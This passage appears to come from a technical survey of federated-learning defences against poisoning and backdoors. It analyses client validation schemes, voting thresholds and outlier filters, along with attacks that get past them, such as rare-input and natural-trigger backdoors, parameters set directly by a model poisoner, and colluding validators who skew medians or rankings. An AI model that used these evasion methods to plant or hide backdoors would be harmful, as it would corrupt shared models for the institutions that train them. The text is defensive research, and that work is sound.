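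The ablation experiments, in which Kabir and colleagues changed one part of FLShield at a time, support this. They compared per-class accuracy with per-class loss under a label-flipping attack on CIFAR-10. With per-class accuracy, the server accepted 26% of the malicious representative models, and the final model recognised only 25% of the attacked class. With per-class loss, the server accepted none of them, and the final model recognised 89%. The accuracy-based version did worse than the undefended model in the main experiment, which recognised 51%. This may be because it filled much of its quota with malicious models and so discarded honest ones.

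Small samples make the problem worse. With ten examples of a class, accuracy can change only in steps of 10 percentage points, while loss changes with every small shift in the predicted probabilities. In another test, the server averaged results across classes instead of using the worst class's result, and recognition of the attacked class fell from 84% to 73%.

Reporting a separate figure for each class also makes it easier to compare reports from validators with different data. Kabir and colleagues gave each validator a set in which half the examples came from one favoured class. The average distance between two validators' reports was 0.0126 if they had the same favoured class and 0.0128 if they had different ones. When each validator instead reported one overall figure per model, those with different favoured classes often disagreed.

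A single wrong label can dominate the average loss. Suppose a validator has 30 examples, 29 with a loss of 0.2 and one that is mislabelled. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.0001, the loss on that example is 9.2 and the average rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Comparing two models on the same examples removes part of this error, and capping the loss from any one example would also help.

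Validators can also report a ranking of the models from best to worst. Rankings remove differences of scale, so one validator with unusually difficult examples does not dominate the result. But they don't show how much worse one model is than the next, and they have the same faults as the measure used to produce them. A ranking by average loss would still put B ahead of A. Ranking by performance on the worst class is safer for a classifier. Kabir and colleagues designed FLShield only for classifiers and consider text generation, which has no comparable classes, a harder case.

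### How many examples and validators

Since chance alone can shift a score by several points, a validator should test the old and new models on the same examples and report the change. Suppose that 6% of examples go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, and with n examples the standard error of the change is

√( (0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / n )

For one validator with 100 examples, the standard error is 3.2 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. For ten validators with 100 examples each, it is 1.0 point, half the size of the fall. If the validators tested each model on a different set of 1,000 examples, the standard error would be 1.8 points.

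Testing each class separately needs more data. If there are ten classes, the 1,000 examples contain only 100 of each, so the standard error for a class is 3.2 points. Taking the worst of the ten also introduces a bias. Even if the new model is no different on average, chance will make its worst class look about 5 points worse, since the lowest of ten independent errors is typically 1.5 standard errors below zero. A fixed pass mark for the worst class has to allow for this. Ranking the models against one another, as FLShield does, largely avoids the problem because the same bias affects them all.

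Clients' data also differ, which adds error that a larger set at each client cannot remove. Let s be the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy from client to client, a its average accuracy, k the number of validators and n the examples each one uses. The standard error of the average accuracy is then roughly

√( (s² + a(1 − a)/n) / k )

With s = 10 points, a = 80%, and ten validators with 100 examples each, this is 3.4 points. Ten times as many examples per validator reduces it only to 3.2 points, but ten times as many validators reduces it to 1.1. Reporting changes instead of levels helps here too, unless the new model's effect varies widely between clients.

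In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) measured how much this noise matters when choosing training settings. They trained models with 16 different settings and chose among them using honest results from a sample of clients. Small samples raised the median error rate of the chosen model by up to 8% on CIFAR-10 and up to 2% on three other datasets. They recommend about 100 validation clients. CIFAR-10 had no more than that in total, so the support for this number comes from the other three datasets, which had between 360 and 10,000.

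FLShield worked with fewer validators. It missed a few malicious updates with 10 validators and none with 15, 20 or 25. Its task was probably easier than choosing between two reasonable training settings, which may differ only slightly, because the malicious models clearly harmed performance on one class.

A biased sample can do more harm than a small one. Newer phones may take part more often, for example, and the model may work better for their owners. Kuo and colleagues simulated this by favouring clients whose data a model already handled well. On CIFAR-10, with small samples, the models selected this way had an error rate of 90%, the same as random guessing. Some models were perfect on a few clients' data and poor everywhere else. The server should draw validators at random from all clients, or deliberately cover the important groups, instead of using whichever clients respond first.

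Adding noise to the scores to protect validators' privacy is difficult with a small panel. Differential privacy adds random noise to the result to hide whether any one client took part. In Kuo and colleagues' method, the scale of the noise is M/(ε · k), where M is the number of tests, k is the number of validators and ε is the privacy budget, with smaller values giving more privacy. For 100 tests, ten validators and ε = 1, the scale is 10, while accuracy lies between 0 and 1. Reducing the noise scale to 0.01, or one percentage point, would take 10,000 validators. Secure computation can hide individual scores without adding noise, but Choi and colleagues report that it remains resource-intensive for larger models and more clients.

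Kuo and colleagues suggest using public data when client scores are too noisy. That is reasonable for choosing training settings, but a defender who validates on public data no longer has a secret validation set. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) examines how many clients and examples are needed to estimate a model's performance reliably. It also aims to guarantee performance for clients who were never tested, including those from a somewhat different population. A group of hospitals that plans to share its model with others would need such a guarantee, since its own validators may not resemble the new users.

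### When an honest model fails

The pass mark has to balance wrongful rejections against missed attacks. Suppose the measured change in accuracy has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and the server rejects any model whose accuracy appears to fall by more than 2 points. The server will then reject about 2% of honest models that leave accuracy unchanged. If it tests ten such models per round, it will wrongly reject at least one in about a fifth of rounds. It will also pass half of the harmful models that actually lower accuracy by 2 points.

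Keeping the best half, as FLShield does, avoids choosing a pass mark but guarantees that the server will reject some honest updates. In the running example, a typical round has nine honest updates and the server keeps only five updates, so it discards at least four honest ones. With no attacker, it discards half of the honest updates. In the CIFAR-10 label-flipping experiments with 40% malicious clients, FLShield kept 91% of honest updates with clusters and 87% with one model per client. These shares would have to be lower with fewer malicious clients.

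Rejections that fall on a different client each time mostly slow training down, but repeatedly rejecting the same client is worse. Kabir and colleagues say that FLShield sometimes beats perfect removal because it also drops honest updates that do not generalise well. Such updates may come from a client with poor data, or from the only client that treats a certain group of patients.

Suppose one of ten hospitals treats children, who make up 10% of all patients. Its update raises the model's accuracy on children from 60% to 75% and lowers its accuracy on adults from 85% to 84%. Accuracy over all patients rises by 0.6 points, but each of the other nine hospitals measures a loss. The children's hospital has the data to show the benefit, but it is not allowed to test its own update. Zhao and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that several clients hold each class of data. Testing each class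 separately does not help if children and adults have the same diseases, because the difference between the two groups then lies within each class.

If only two of FLShield's validators have enough examples of a rare disease, the server fills in the figures for the others. The table of scores then looks complete, but those two validators have in effect decided the result. The server should record how many validators tested each class and count each client's rejections. If one client fails repeatedly, the operator can look for a second source of similar data before excluding it. In the meantime, reducing the weight of the client's updates, as Zhao and colleagues do when a single validator objects, loses less honest work than rejecting them, though it also lets part of a malicious update through.

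Clients can also choose a model themselves. Mazetto and Zarpelão (2026) propose a way to do this in *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. The server puts clients into random, partly overlapping groups, averages each group into one model and sends all the group models to every client. Each client tests them on its private data and continues training from the one with the best F1-score, a measure of how well a model classifies examples. The children's hospital could thus keep a model that suits its patients. When training ends, however, a client classifies each new example by a majority vote of all the group models, and most of these may suit adults better. The method also depends on poisoning lowering the F1-score, and every client has to download every group's model in every round.

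### Cross-site evaluation in current software

NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source framework for federated learning, already includes much of the machinery for client validation. NVIDIA's *Cross Site Model Evaluation / Federated Evaluation* describes a workflow that tests every client's model on every other client's data and collects the results in a matrix. With four hospitals, the accuracies might look like this:

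| Model trained by | A's data | B's data | C's data | D's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 84% | 83% | 61% |
| B | 85% | – | 84% | 60% |
| C | 52% | 50% | – | 41% |
| D | 70% | 71% | 69% | – |

D's model does poorly on the other hospitals' data, and their models do poorly on D's, which suggests that D is honest but has unusual patients. C's model does badly everywhere, but A's and B's models work well on C's data, which suggests that C's model is faulty or poisoned. The comparison helps show whether a model was wrongly rejected, as long as C and D report honestly.

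NVIDIA's tutorial *Hello Cross-Site Validation* runs the tests after training. This is a good final check, but by then a poisoned update has already affected the global model. The workflow also sends individual clients' models to other clients, who could try to reconstruct training data from them. In a version described in NVIDIA's *Client Controlled Workflows*, clients send their models directly to one another and only the results go to the server. This protects the models from the server but not from the other clients. NVIDIA recommends applying privacy filters to the models if this is a concern.

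Two other frameworks let clients evaluate the shared model. In OpenFL's *Federated Evaluation*, each client tests the model on its own data and the server combines the results. In Flower, the operator can set the share of clients that evaluate in each round, the minimum number, and how much data they use. An example in Flower's documentation has 20% of clients evaluate, with a minimum of two. With ten clients, that gives two validators, too few to reliably detect a fall of a few points. To use these tools as a defence, operators must raise these numbers, have clients report losses by class, and add a rule that rejects or down-weights models before they enter the next round.

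## Backdoors that ordinary accuracy does not show

Validators can test a model only on the examples they hold, and only the attacker knows which inputs trigger a backdoor. An honest validator with clean, correctly labelled data can therefore approve a model that gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

### What clean validation data measure

Suppose a backdoor makes a model misclassify every triggered input and lowers its ordinary accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Even if nothing else changed, a validator with 100 ordinary examples would see no new mistakes in 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82% of cases.

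Honest training also changes some answers in every round, which makes the loss even harder to detect. If 1.1% of examples go from right to wrong and 0.9% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 0.2 points, but the standard error of the measured change with 100 examples is 1.4 points, seven times the loss. Pooling the results of ten such validators would reduce the standard error to 0.45 points. They would need about 20,000 examples in total for the loss to reach two standard errors. Even then, the loss would not prove an attack, because an honest update can also lower accuracy by 0.2 points.

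A backdoor can work while barely lowering ordinary accuracy. Kabir and colleagues tested a distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client trains on one part of the trigger. On CIFAR-10 with no defence, the final model gave the attacker's answer on 66% of pictures containing the trigger. Its ordinary accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 79.1% when the server removed every malicious update.

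More validation data would not help against a perfect backdoor. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2024), in *CrowdGuard*, write the attacker's goal roughly as

f\*(x) = t if x contains the trigger, and f\*(x) = f(x) otherwise

where f is the model without the attack, f\* is the model with it, and t is the attacker's chosen answer. If the attacker achieves this exactly, the two models give the same answers on all clean data, and no test of those answers can tell them apart.

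Validators may hold pictures with a natural trigger by chance, such as a car in front of a striped wall. But if one picture in 10,000 contains the trigger, a pool of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Even then, a single misclassified picture among 1,000 would not make anyone suspicious.

### The argument from side effects

The same parameters handle ordinary and triggered inputs, so defenders hope that training a model to respond to a trigger will always disturb its handling of ordinary inputs at least slightly. BaFFLe checks per-class errors for disturbances large enough to change the model's answers, while FLShield checks the loss for smaller ones.

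Kabir and colleagues attribute the side effect to the clean examples the attacker has to leave out. A malicious client that puts 8 poisoned examples in each batch of 64 has room for only 56 clean ones, so it gets an eighth less training on the ordinary task. Its model reduces the ordinary loss by less than the honest models do, so FLShield ranks it lower. The score fell as the number of poisoned examples in each batch increased.

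With very few poisoned examples per batch, malicious models ranked in the half that FLShield accepts. But with fewer than 8 per batch, the backdoor failed even when the server averaged all updates. With 4 per batch, the final model gave the attacker's answer on only 3.3% of triggered inputs, about the same as when the server removes every malicious update. In these tests, every backdoor that worked also raised the loss enough for validators to notice. Changes in per-class accuracy did not distinguish the malicious models from the honest ones.

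The threshold of 8 applies to one attack and one training set-up. A malicious client that controls its own software does not have to keep its batches at 64, so it could add poisoned examples without leaving out clean ones. It could also plant the backdoor more slowly, over more rounds. The score gap between honest and malicious models was already smaller for this backdoor than for label flipping, so a more careful attacker might evade detection with only small changes.

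### Rare inputs that look natural

Side effects should be smallest when the triggered inputs are unlike anything in the clients' data. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes such backdoors. The attacker picks natural inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in training or test data, and gives them a wrong label, such as labelling pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks.

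Honest clients have few or no such pictures, so their training does little to correct the wrong label, and their validation sets do not test for it. The attacker also needs to change the model's predictions only where there are almost no ordinary examples, so the model can still classify pictures of other planes correctly, with nearly the same loss.

Kabir and colleagues tested FLShield against this attack and against a semantic backdoor for green cars. The table shows how often the final model gave the attacker's answer on triggered inputs:

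| Attack | No defence | FLShield with clusters | FLShield with one model per client | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, trigger split among clients | 56.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger split among clients | 66.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Southwest planes as trucks | 85.7% | 9.2% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, green cars as birds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With FLShield, the model mistook about 9% of the Southwest planes for trucks, nearly the same share as when every malicious update was removed, so FLShield eliminated nearly all of the attack's effect. The two rates, 9.2% and 8.7%, are consistent with a test set of 196 planes, where they would differ by one picture. FLShield did less well on the loan records with a split trigger, where only the version with clusters matched the result of removing every malicious update.

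FLShield probably caught the rare-plane backdoor because the malicious clients trained partly on those planes and so learned the ordinary task less well. An attacker who kept the loss low on every class would be a harder test. Kabir and colleagues designed attacks against FLShield itself, but these attacks relied on malicious validators falsifying their reports and did not hide the backdoor any better.

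### Newer attacks

It is still largely unknown whether client validation withstands the attacks of 2025 and 2026. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing defences against a recent attack called A3FL, with the same numbers of clients as the running example. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 98% to 100% of the time against five of the six. Krum held it to 10%, but the resulting model was only 45% accurate. None of the six defences has clients vote on one another's models, although the paper discusses FLShield and CrowdGuard.

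*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) reports that backdoors needing no added trigger got past ten defences without harming ordinary accuracy, and that they could succeed with only 0.1% of clients malicious if the attack lasted long enough. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, revealed failures in leading defences that earlier tests had missed, especially when clients participated in realistic patterns or attackers adapted their triggers.

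*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested FLShield against backdoor attacks on federations whose clients add noise to their updates for differential privacy. FLShield kept malicious and honest updates at about the same rate, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. FLShield's earlier results came from training without such noise, so operators who use it should not rely on them. The study did not test CrowdGuard.

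### Looking inside the model

A neural network processes an input in layers, each passing a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Two models can both answer "car" with quite different activations. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker can keep a model's answers to ordinary inputs unchanged but must alter the behaviour of at least some neurons in its deeper layers. Their defence, CrowdGuard, therefore has validators compare activations in every layer.

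The server sends each validator all the models that clients submitted in the round. The validator runs its own examples through each submitted model and through the current global model. For every example and layer, it measures the Euclidean distance between the two models' activations and how much they differ in direction.

These distances alone do not reveal a backdoor, because honest training changes activations too. The validator therefore uses its own model, which it knows to be honest, as a yardstick. If d is the distance for the submitted model and d₀ the distance for the validator's own model, it computes r = d/d₀ and then

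s = (r − 1)², with a minus sign if r is below 1

Suppose d₀ is 0.20, another honest model's distance is 0.22 and a backdoored model's is 0.30. The other honest model then has r = 1.1 and s = 0.01, and the backdoored model has r = 1.5 and s = 0.25. The backdoored model's distance is about a third larger than the other honest model's, but its score is 25 times as large.

The validator averages the scores separately for each class and layer, which gives it a long row of numbers per model. It then reduces each row to a single value using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of these numbers that varies most between the models. Since most clients are assumed honest, the median value should belong to an honest model. If all the models are honest, the values above the median should be spread out much like those below it.

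The validator uses statistical tests to compare the two sides' means, variances and overall distributions, and also checks for outliers. If it finds a significant difference in any of these, it divides the models into two clusters and marks the smaller one as poisoned. It repeats this on the remaining models until it finds no more significant differences, so it can detect several different backdoors in one round. It then sends the server a vote on each model.

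In the main experiment, 9 of 20 clients were malicious and tried to plant a semantic backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. The clients held very different data. Here are the results after one round:

| Defence | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 62.0% |
| No defence | 80% | 61.5% |
| Client tests by Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 61.2% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| Median | 0% | 10.0% |
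| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

The attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only half a point, and the accuracy-based client tests missed it. The median stopped the backdoor but left the model no better than random guessing. Every backdoor success rate in the table is a multiple of 20%, so the researchers may have measured it on as few as five pictures. CrowdGuard identified all 9 malicious models and all 11 honest ones, and this result does not depend on those pictures.

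In a test by Rieger and colleagues, BaFFLe failed to detect a backdoor that worked 80% of the time, although in its developers' own experiments a panel of ten clients had caught nearly every adaptive attack. Rieger and colleagues used a less fully trained model, whose error rates probably vary more from round to round. This would make BaFFLe's comparison with past rounds less sensitive.

CrowdGuard's detection rate stayed perfect when 10% to 90% of the malicious clients' data was poisoned, when up to 49 of 100 clients were malicious, and with three kinds of trigger. It failed only in the first round of training from a randomly initialised model. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the results table implies that it rejected every one. Either way, the model did not learn the backdoor, and detection was perfect from the next round on.

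Rieger and colleagues also tested CrowdGuard against two adaptive attacks. One attacker kept its model's parameters close to the global model's, and the other imitated the activations that an honest model produced on the attacker's own data. CrowdGuard detected both because, the researchers explain, attackers cannot adapt to data they do not have. As with accuracy tests, this protection should be weakest when all clients hold similar data.

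Each validator has to receive every client's model, which would normally expose the clients' training data, so Rieger and colleagues run the tests inside secure hardware. Checking 20 models took about 30 seconds inside the secure hardware, compared with 18 seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Searching for the trigger

Validators can also try to work out the trigger from the model. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, a method for doing this in networks without a server. In these networks, each participant trains its own model, exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages what it receives.

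Before averaging, a participant examines each neighbour's model. For every class, it searches for a small patch that, when added to the participant's own pictures, makes the model predict that class. If a patch works on enough of the pictures, the participant suspects a backdoor. In the experiments, each participant used at most one validation picture per class. So few are enough because the participant creates the triggered inputs itself and does not have to detect a small drop in accuracy.

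A patch can seem to trigger a label even when nobody has attacked the model. If most of the sender's pictures show dogs, for example, its model may be biased towards "dog", and many different patches will seem to trigger that answer. The participant therefore asks the sender's other neighbours what patches they found. These tend to be similar and in the same place if the model has a real trigger, and unrelated scatterings of pixels otherwise. The participant rejects the model only if enough neighbours report a similar patch.

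On CIFAR-10 divided very unevenly among 16 participants, two of them malicious, participants who relied only on their own searches rejected 82% of all updates, and accuracy was 13 points lower than with perfect removal. When they also took the second step of consulting their neighbours, they rejected 14%, and accuracy was within 3 points of perfect removal. The backdoor's success rate fell from 78.0% without a defence to 6.9%. On handwritten characters it fell from 99.8% to zero.

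ARGUS still makes mistakes in individual rounds. In CIFAR-10 experiments, participants accepted about 20% of malicious updates and rejected 1.1% of honest ones. They make up for the misses by permanently excluding neighbours whose updates they repeatedly reject.

FedBAP uses a similar search to train the model to ignore triggers, rather than to decide which updates to reject. Clients look for a patch that resembles the likely trigger, put it on some of their own pictures and train on these with the correct labels. In the test where five of six other defences failed, this reduced A3FL's success rate to 2.4% on average, and the model was 89% accurate.

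Both methods look for a small patch, so they are poorly suited to finding a semantic trigger such as a striped background. Biswas and colleagues state that semantic backdoors are outside ARGUS's scope. CrowdGuard did detect a semantic backdoor in its tests, since it requires no knowledge of what the trigger looks like.

### Signs an operator can watch for

Backdoors can also show in the parameters. *FedSurrogate* (2026) points out that they tend to be concentrated in a few layers, so a check on the whole update mixes a strong signal with millions of unaffected parameters. *FedSurrogate* therefore selects the most informative layers in each round. Rieger and colleagues check every layer, because an attacker who knew that some layers were unchecked could hide the backdoor there.

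The signs differ in how much access they require and in which backdoors are likely to escape them:

| Sign | What validators or the server must inspect | Backdoors likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| A model reduces the loss on some class by less than the others do | Single updates or averages of several | Rare inputs, if the attacker also trains thoroughly on ordinary data |
| A model's activations on ordinary data stand out from the others' | Every client's model | Changes that have no effect until the trigger appears |
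| Several validators find a similar patch that produces one answer | Any model, including the global one | Natural triggers |
| An update's unusual changes are concentrated in a few layers | Every client's update | Changes spread over many layers |

Ordinary secure aggregation hides individual models and updates, so it rules out the checks on activations and layers. Validators could still search the global model for patches, but finding one would not identify the client that planted the backdoor.

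Some backdoors would leave no sign on clean validation data. A network can contain a neuron that outputs zero on every ordinary input and a positive number only when the trigger is present. On clean data, that neuron does not affect later activations, the loss or the answer. Training on poisoned examples probably seldom separates the backdoor from ordinary behaviour this completely, which may be why CrowdGuard did so well, but a model poisoner can set parameters directly. Comparing the updates might still reveal the changed parameters.

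Validators also cannot check how the model classifies inputs that belong to none of its classes. Suppose a model classifies pictures of skin growths as benign or malignant, and an attacker trains it to label burns as benign. Neither label is correct for a burn, so clients have no reason to keep labelled pictures of burns for validation.

An operator can improve the odds of catching a backdoor with a natural trigger by having validators deliberately collect unusual cases, such as scans from rare machines or pictures taken in odd surroundings. A successful backdoor changes the answer on most triggered inputs, so a few suitable examples are enough. For example, a clean model mistakes about 9% of Southwest planes for trucks. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it mistakes all five planes in a set of five pictures for trucks is 0.09⁵, or about 1 in 170,000. However, the operator has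 to guess which rare inputs an attacker would choose.

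## How to combine scores when some validators lie

Validators are clients, so an attacker who controls some of the clients in a federation will sometimes control some of the validators. The server cannot repeat a validator's test because it does not have the validator's data. A false score can therefore look much like an honest score from a client with unusual examples, so the server has to combine scores in a way that limits how much a few lying validators can change the result.

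### What a false report can achieve

A lying validator can approve a poisoned model, which helps another malicious client get its update into the global model. It can also object to a good one. If enough validators object in every round, the server keeps going back to the old model and training stalls. If they object only to one client's updates, the global model learns nothing from that client's data. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) calls this bad-mouthing and describes it as a way for an institution to damage a rival's reputation.

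Clients may send false scores without planning an attack, for example by making up random scores or copying another client's to save computing time. *BlockFLow* (2020) prevents copying by having clients commit to encrypted scores before anyone reveals theirs. Some clients will also fail to respond. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the server could count their missing votes as approval, but malicious validators could then help a poisoned model get accepted by not voting.

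A strict rule against validators approving poisoned models makes it easier for them to block good ones, and vice versa. One liar can stall training if a single objection is enough to reject a model, and can get any poisoned model accepted if rejection has to be unanimous.

### Mean and median

Suppose ten validators test a poisoned update and a good one, and each reports the change in accuracy as a number between −1 and 1. Seven are honest and report −0.20 for the poisoned update and 0.02 for the good one. The other three lie and report 1 and −1. The means are

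poisoned: (7 × −0.20 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 0.16

good: (7 × 0.02 + 3 × −1) / 10 ≈ −0.29

so the server ranks the poisoned update first. The liars do not even need extreme numbers. Reports of 0.26 and −0.26 would be enough to reverse the order, so rejecting impossible or absurd scores does not make the mean safe.

The median depends only on the middle of the ranked scores. Here it is −0.20 for the poisoned update and 0.02 for the good one, the same as if nobody had lied. *BlockFLow* uses the median for this reason. If fewer than half of the validators lie, the median stays within the range of the honest scores, and the paper concludes that colluding clients cannot materially affect the result.

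That conclusion holds only if the honest scores are close together. Suppose they vary, because the poisoned update does most of its damage on examples that only some clients have:

| Update | Scores from seven honest validators | Scores from three liars | Median of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | −0.30, −0.25, −0.20, −0.10, 0, 0.01, 0.03 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.005 |
| Good | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0, −0.02, −0.05 | −1, −1, −1 | −0.01 |

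Both medians are within the honest range, but the poisoned update now ranks first. Without the liars, the medians would have been −0.10 and 0.02. The liars' three high scores move the middle of the ranking up to the fifth and sixth lowest honest scores, which come from validators who saw no harm.

The server can fix this by choosing validators with the right data. Suppose the poisoned update only makes the model worse at recognising dogs, and the four validators who measured a clear fall are the ones with enough pictures of dogs. The server could use only the scores of clients who say they have such pictures. The three liars will say so too, which raises their share of the panel from 30% to 43%. But the panel no longer includes the honest validators who could not measure the harm, so the median for the poisoned update falls to −0.10, while the median for the good one cannot be lower than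 −0.05, the worst honest score it received.

### How many objections should reject a model

When validators vote instead of sending numbers, the server must choose q, the minimum number of objections needed to reject a model. Suppose there are n validators, of whom m lie and h = n − m are honest, and a share r of the honest ones judge a model correctly.

If the model is poisoned, the liars approve it and only the r · h honest validators who recognise the problem object. The server rejects it if

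r · h ≥ q

If the model is good, the liars object, and so do the (1 − r) · h honest validators who are mistaken. The server accepts it if

m + (1 − r) · h < q

Because m + h = n, the left-hand side of the second condition equals n − r · h. A threshold that satisfies both conditions has to lie above n − r · h and no higher than r · h, which is possible only if

r · h > n/2

The honest validators who judge correctly must therefore outnumber everyone else on the panel. With ten validators and r = 0.75, three liars leave 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 correct votes, just over half, so a threshold of five works. Four liars leave 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 correct votes, so no threshold works.

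This derivation follows Andreina and colleagues, who use it to set the threshold in BaFFLe. One sentence in their paper defines r as the share of honest validators who err, but the formula makes sense only if r is the share who are right.

The condition concerns averages, and a panel that barely satisfies it performs badly in practice. The table assumes ten validators, a threshold of five objections, and honest validators whose mistakes are independent:

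| Honest validators who judge correctly | Liars | Poisoned models rejected | Good models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 98% | 8% |
| 75% | 1 | 95% | 17% |
| 75% | 3 | 76% | 56% |
| 95% | 3 | 99.6% | 4% |

With three liars and r = 0.75, the server rejects more than half of all good models. Raising r to 0.95 prevents most of these rejections, even with the same three liars. More examples per validator, separate results for each class and a better choice of validators all raise r, so they also protect against lying.

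Andreina and colleagues recommend a threshold of five to seven objections out of ten. In their test of adaptive attacks, up to half of the validators misjudged a poisoned model, and from this they estimate that the panel could tolerate three liars. The estimate requires only that the honest validators who object outnumber the liars:

0.5 · (10 − m) > m, so m < 3.33

This leaves out honest validators who object to good models. It also does not fit the recommended threshold of five objections. If three liars approve a poisoned model and half of the seven honest validators object, the model receives only three or four objections, too few to reject it.

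False alarms from honest validators also reduce the number of liars a vote can tolerate. When BaFFLe's server judged alone, with at most roughly ten clients' worth of data, it wrongly objected to 11% to 19% of clean models. Suppose each honest validator wrongly objects to 15% of clean models. Three liars who object to everything then need only two mistaken objections from the other seven validators to reach five, which happens for about 28% of clean models. BaFFLe's experiments did not include lying validators, so its reported detection rates do not cover this case.

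### How often liars control a panel

When the server draws validators at random, the share who lie varies from round to round. Zheng and colleagues propose FedReview, a defence in which clients rank one another's updates. They write that if 20% of clients are malicious and the server draws at least ten validators, honest validators are at least as numerous as malicious ones more than 99% of the time.

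The figure is right, but it counts a five-to-five tie as safe. For ten validators from a large federation, honest ones strictly outnumber liars in 96.7% of draws. About three rounds in 100 therefore lack an honest majority. In a federation of 100 clients, such as the one in most of their experiments, the share is slightly better, at 97.5%. The next table gives the chance that a panel from a large federation has no honest majority:

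| Malicious clients | 10 validators | 11 validators | 21 validators | 51 validators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 15% | 8% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 25% | 17% | 7% |

Adding an eleventh validator removes ties and cuts the risk by almost two-thirds when 20% of clients are malicious. Very small panels are risky. The scheme by Zhao and colleagues discards a sub-model if two validators on a panel of three object. At the same 20%, at least two of the three are malicious about 10% of the time.

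An honest majority is also not enough if honest validators make mistakes. With ten validators and r = 0.75, four liars are enough to leave the server without a workable threshold. If 20% of clients are malicious, a panel contains four or more malicious validators in about 12% of rounds. In the running example, where 10% are malicious, this happens in about 0.8% of rounds.

Choosing validators at random does not help when the same ten hospitals all validate in every round. If one of them is dishonest, it scores every update, except its own if the server bars members from testing their own updates. However, it is only one of the ten validators.

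### Rankings and majority votes in FedReview

FedReview picks its validators from the clients that did not train in the current round, so none of them can judge its own update. The server sends them every submitted update, which exposes individual updates to other clients. Each validator adds each update to the global model and computes the resulting model's loss on its own training data. It then reports a ranking of the updates and an estimate of how many are poisoned.

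To estimate how many updates are poisoned, the validator finds the median loss and the median distance of the losses from it. It then counts every update whose loss is more than that distance above the median loss. Suppose the losses are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55, 2.10 and 2.30, and the last two updates are poisoned. The median loss is 0.515 and the median distance is 0.02, so the cut-off is 0.535. The validator reports three suspects, including the honest update with a loss of 0.55.

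The server takes the median of the validators' estimates, here three. Each validator's three worst-ranked updates then get one vote against them, and the server removes the three updates with the most votes. If seven validators are honest, each poisoned update receives seven votes. The three liars can rank the poisoned updates best and vote against honest ones, but this adds at most three votes to any update. The server therefore removes both poisoned updates and one honest update.

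Under this rule, FedReview will tend to drop two or three of ten updates even when nobody attacks, because half of all losses are further from the median than the typical distance, and about half of those are above the median. When Zheng and colleagues tested this without an attack, it did no visible harm. On Purchase-100, accuracy was 85.7% with FedReview and 85.5% with plain averaging, but all clients there had similar data, and a client with rare data could fare worse.

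The main tests included lying validators. The attacker controlled 20% of the clients. When the server chose one of them to train, it sent the cancellation attack with a factor of 5, and when the server chose one to validate, it ranked the malicious updates above the honest ones. These are the final accuracies:

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, attack | Best rival defence, attack | FedReview, attack |
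|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 85.5% | 0.4% | 52.1% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 81.1% | 2.1% | 62.8% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 10.0% | 66.2% | 84.6% |
| FEMNIST | 62.5% | 3.4% | 51.4% | 56.5% |

FedReview lost between 2 and 6 points, while every competing method lost at least 11. Majority voting can therefore withstand a realistic number of false rankings when the poisoned updates are clearly harmful. An update equal to the honest average multiplied by −5 raises the loss on almost anyone's data, so nearly all honest validators will have agreed, making r, as defined above, close to 1.

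FedReview reports that its defence also limited the damage from an adaptive attack. When the data was non-IID and validators tested on a sample with equal numbers from each class, accuracy was usually 2% to 4% below plain averaging without an attack. The paper does not test backdoors. A backdoor that hardly changes the ordinary loss would leave honest validators with rankings close to random, and three coordinated votes could then decide which updates the server removes.

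### Removing suspicious reports in FLShield

FLShield's server discards outlying validator reports before averaging the rest. It treats each validator's numbers as a single point, fits an ellipse around most of the points and ignores those outside it.

Kabir and colleagues tested what happens without this filter. They used CIFAR-10 with label flipping and 40% malicious clients, who also falsified their reports when they served as validators:

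| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates rejected | 100% | 10% |
| Honest updates kept | 87% | 27% |
| Examples of the attacked class recognised | 83.4% | 15.7% |

Without the filter, lying validators made the defence favour malicious updates. When four of the ten updates in a round were malicious, so were about 70% of the accepted updates. Even the undefended model had recognised 51% of the attacked class, so validation without such a filter can be much worse than no validation.

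Two other standard outlier detectors gave the same results as the ellipse, with IID data and with two kinds of non-IID data. Scoring each class separately made honest reports so alike that almost any false report stood out. Filtering would be riskier if honest reports differed more, because it might remove the only validator with enough examples to notice an attack.

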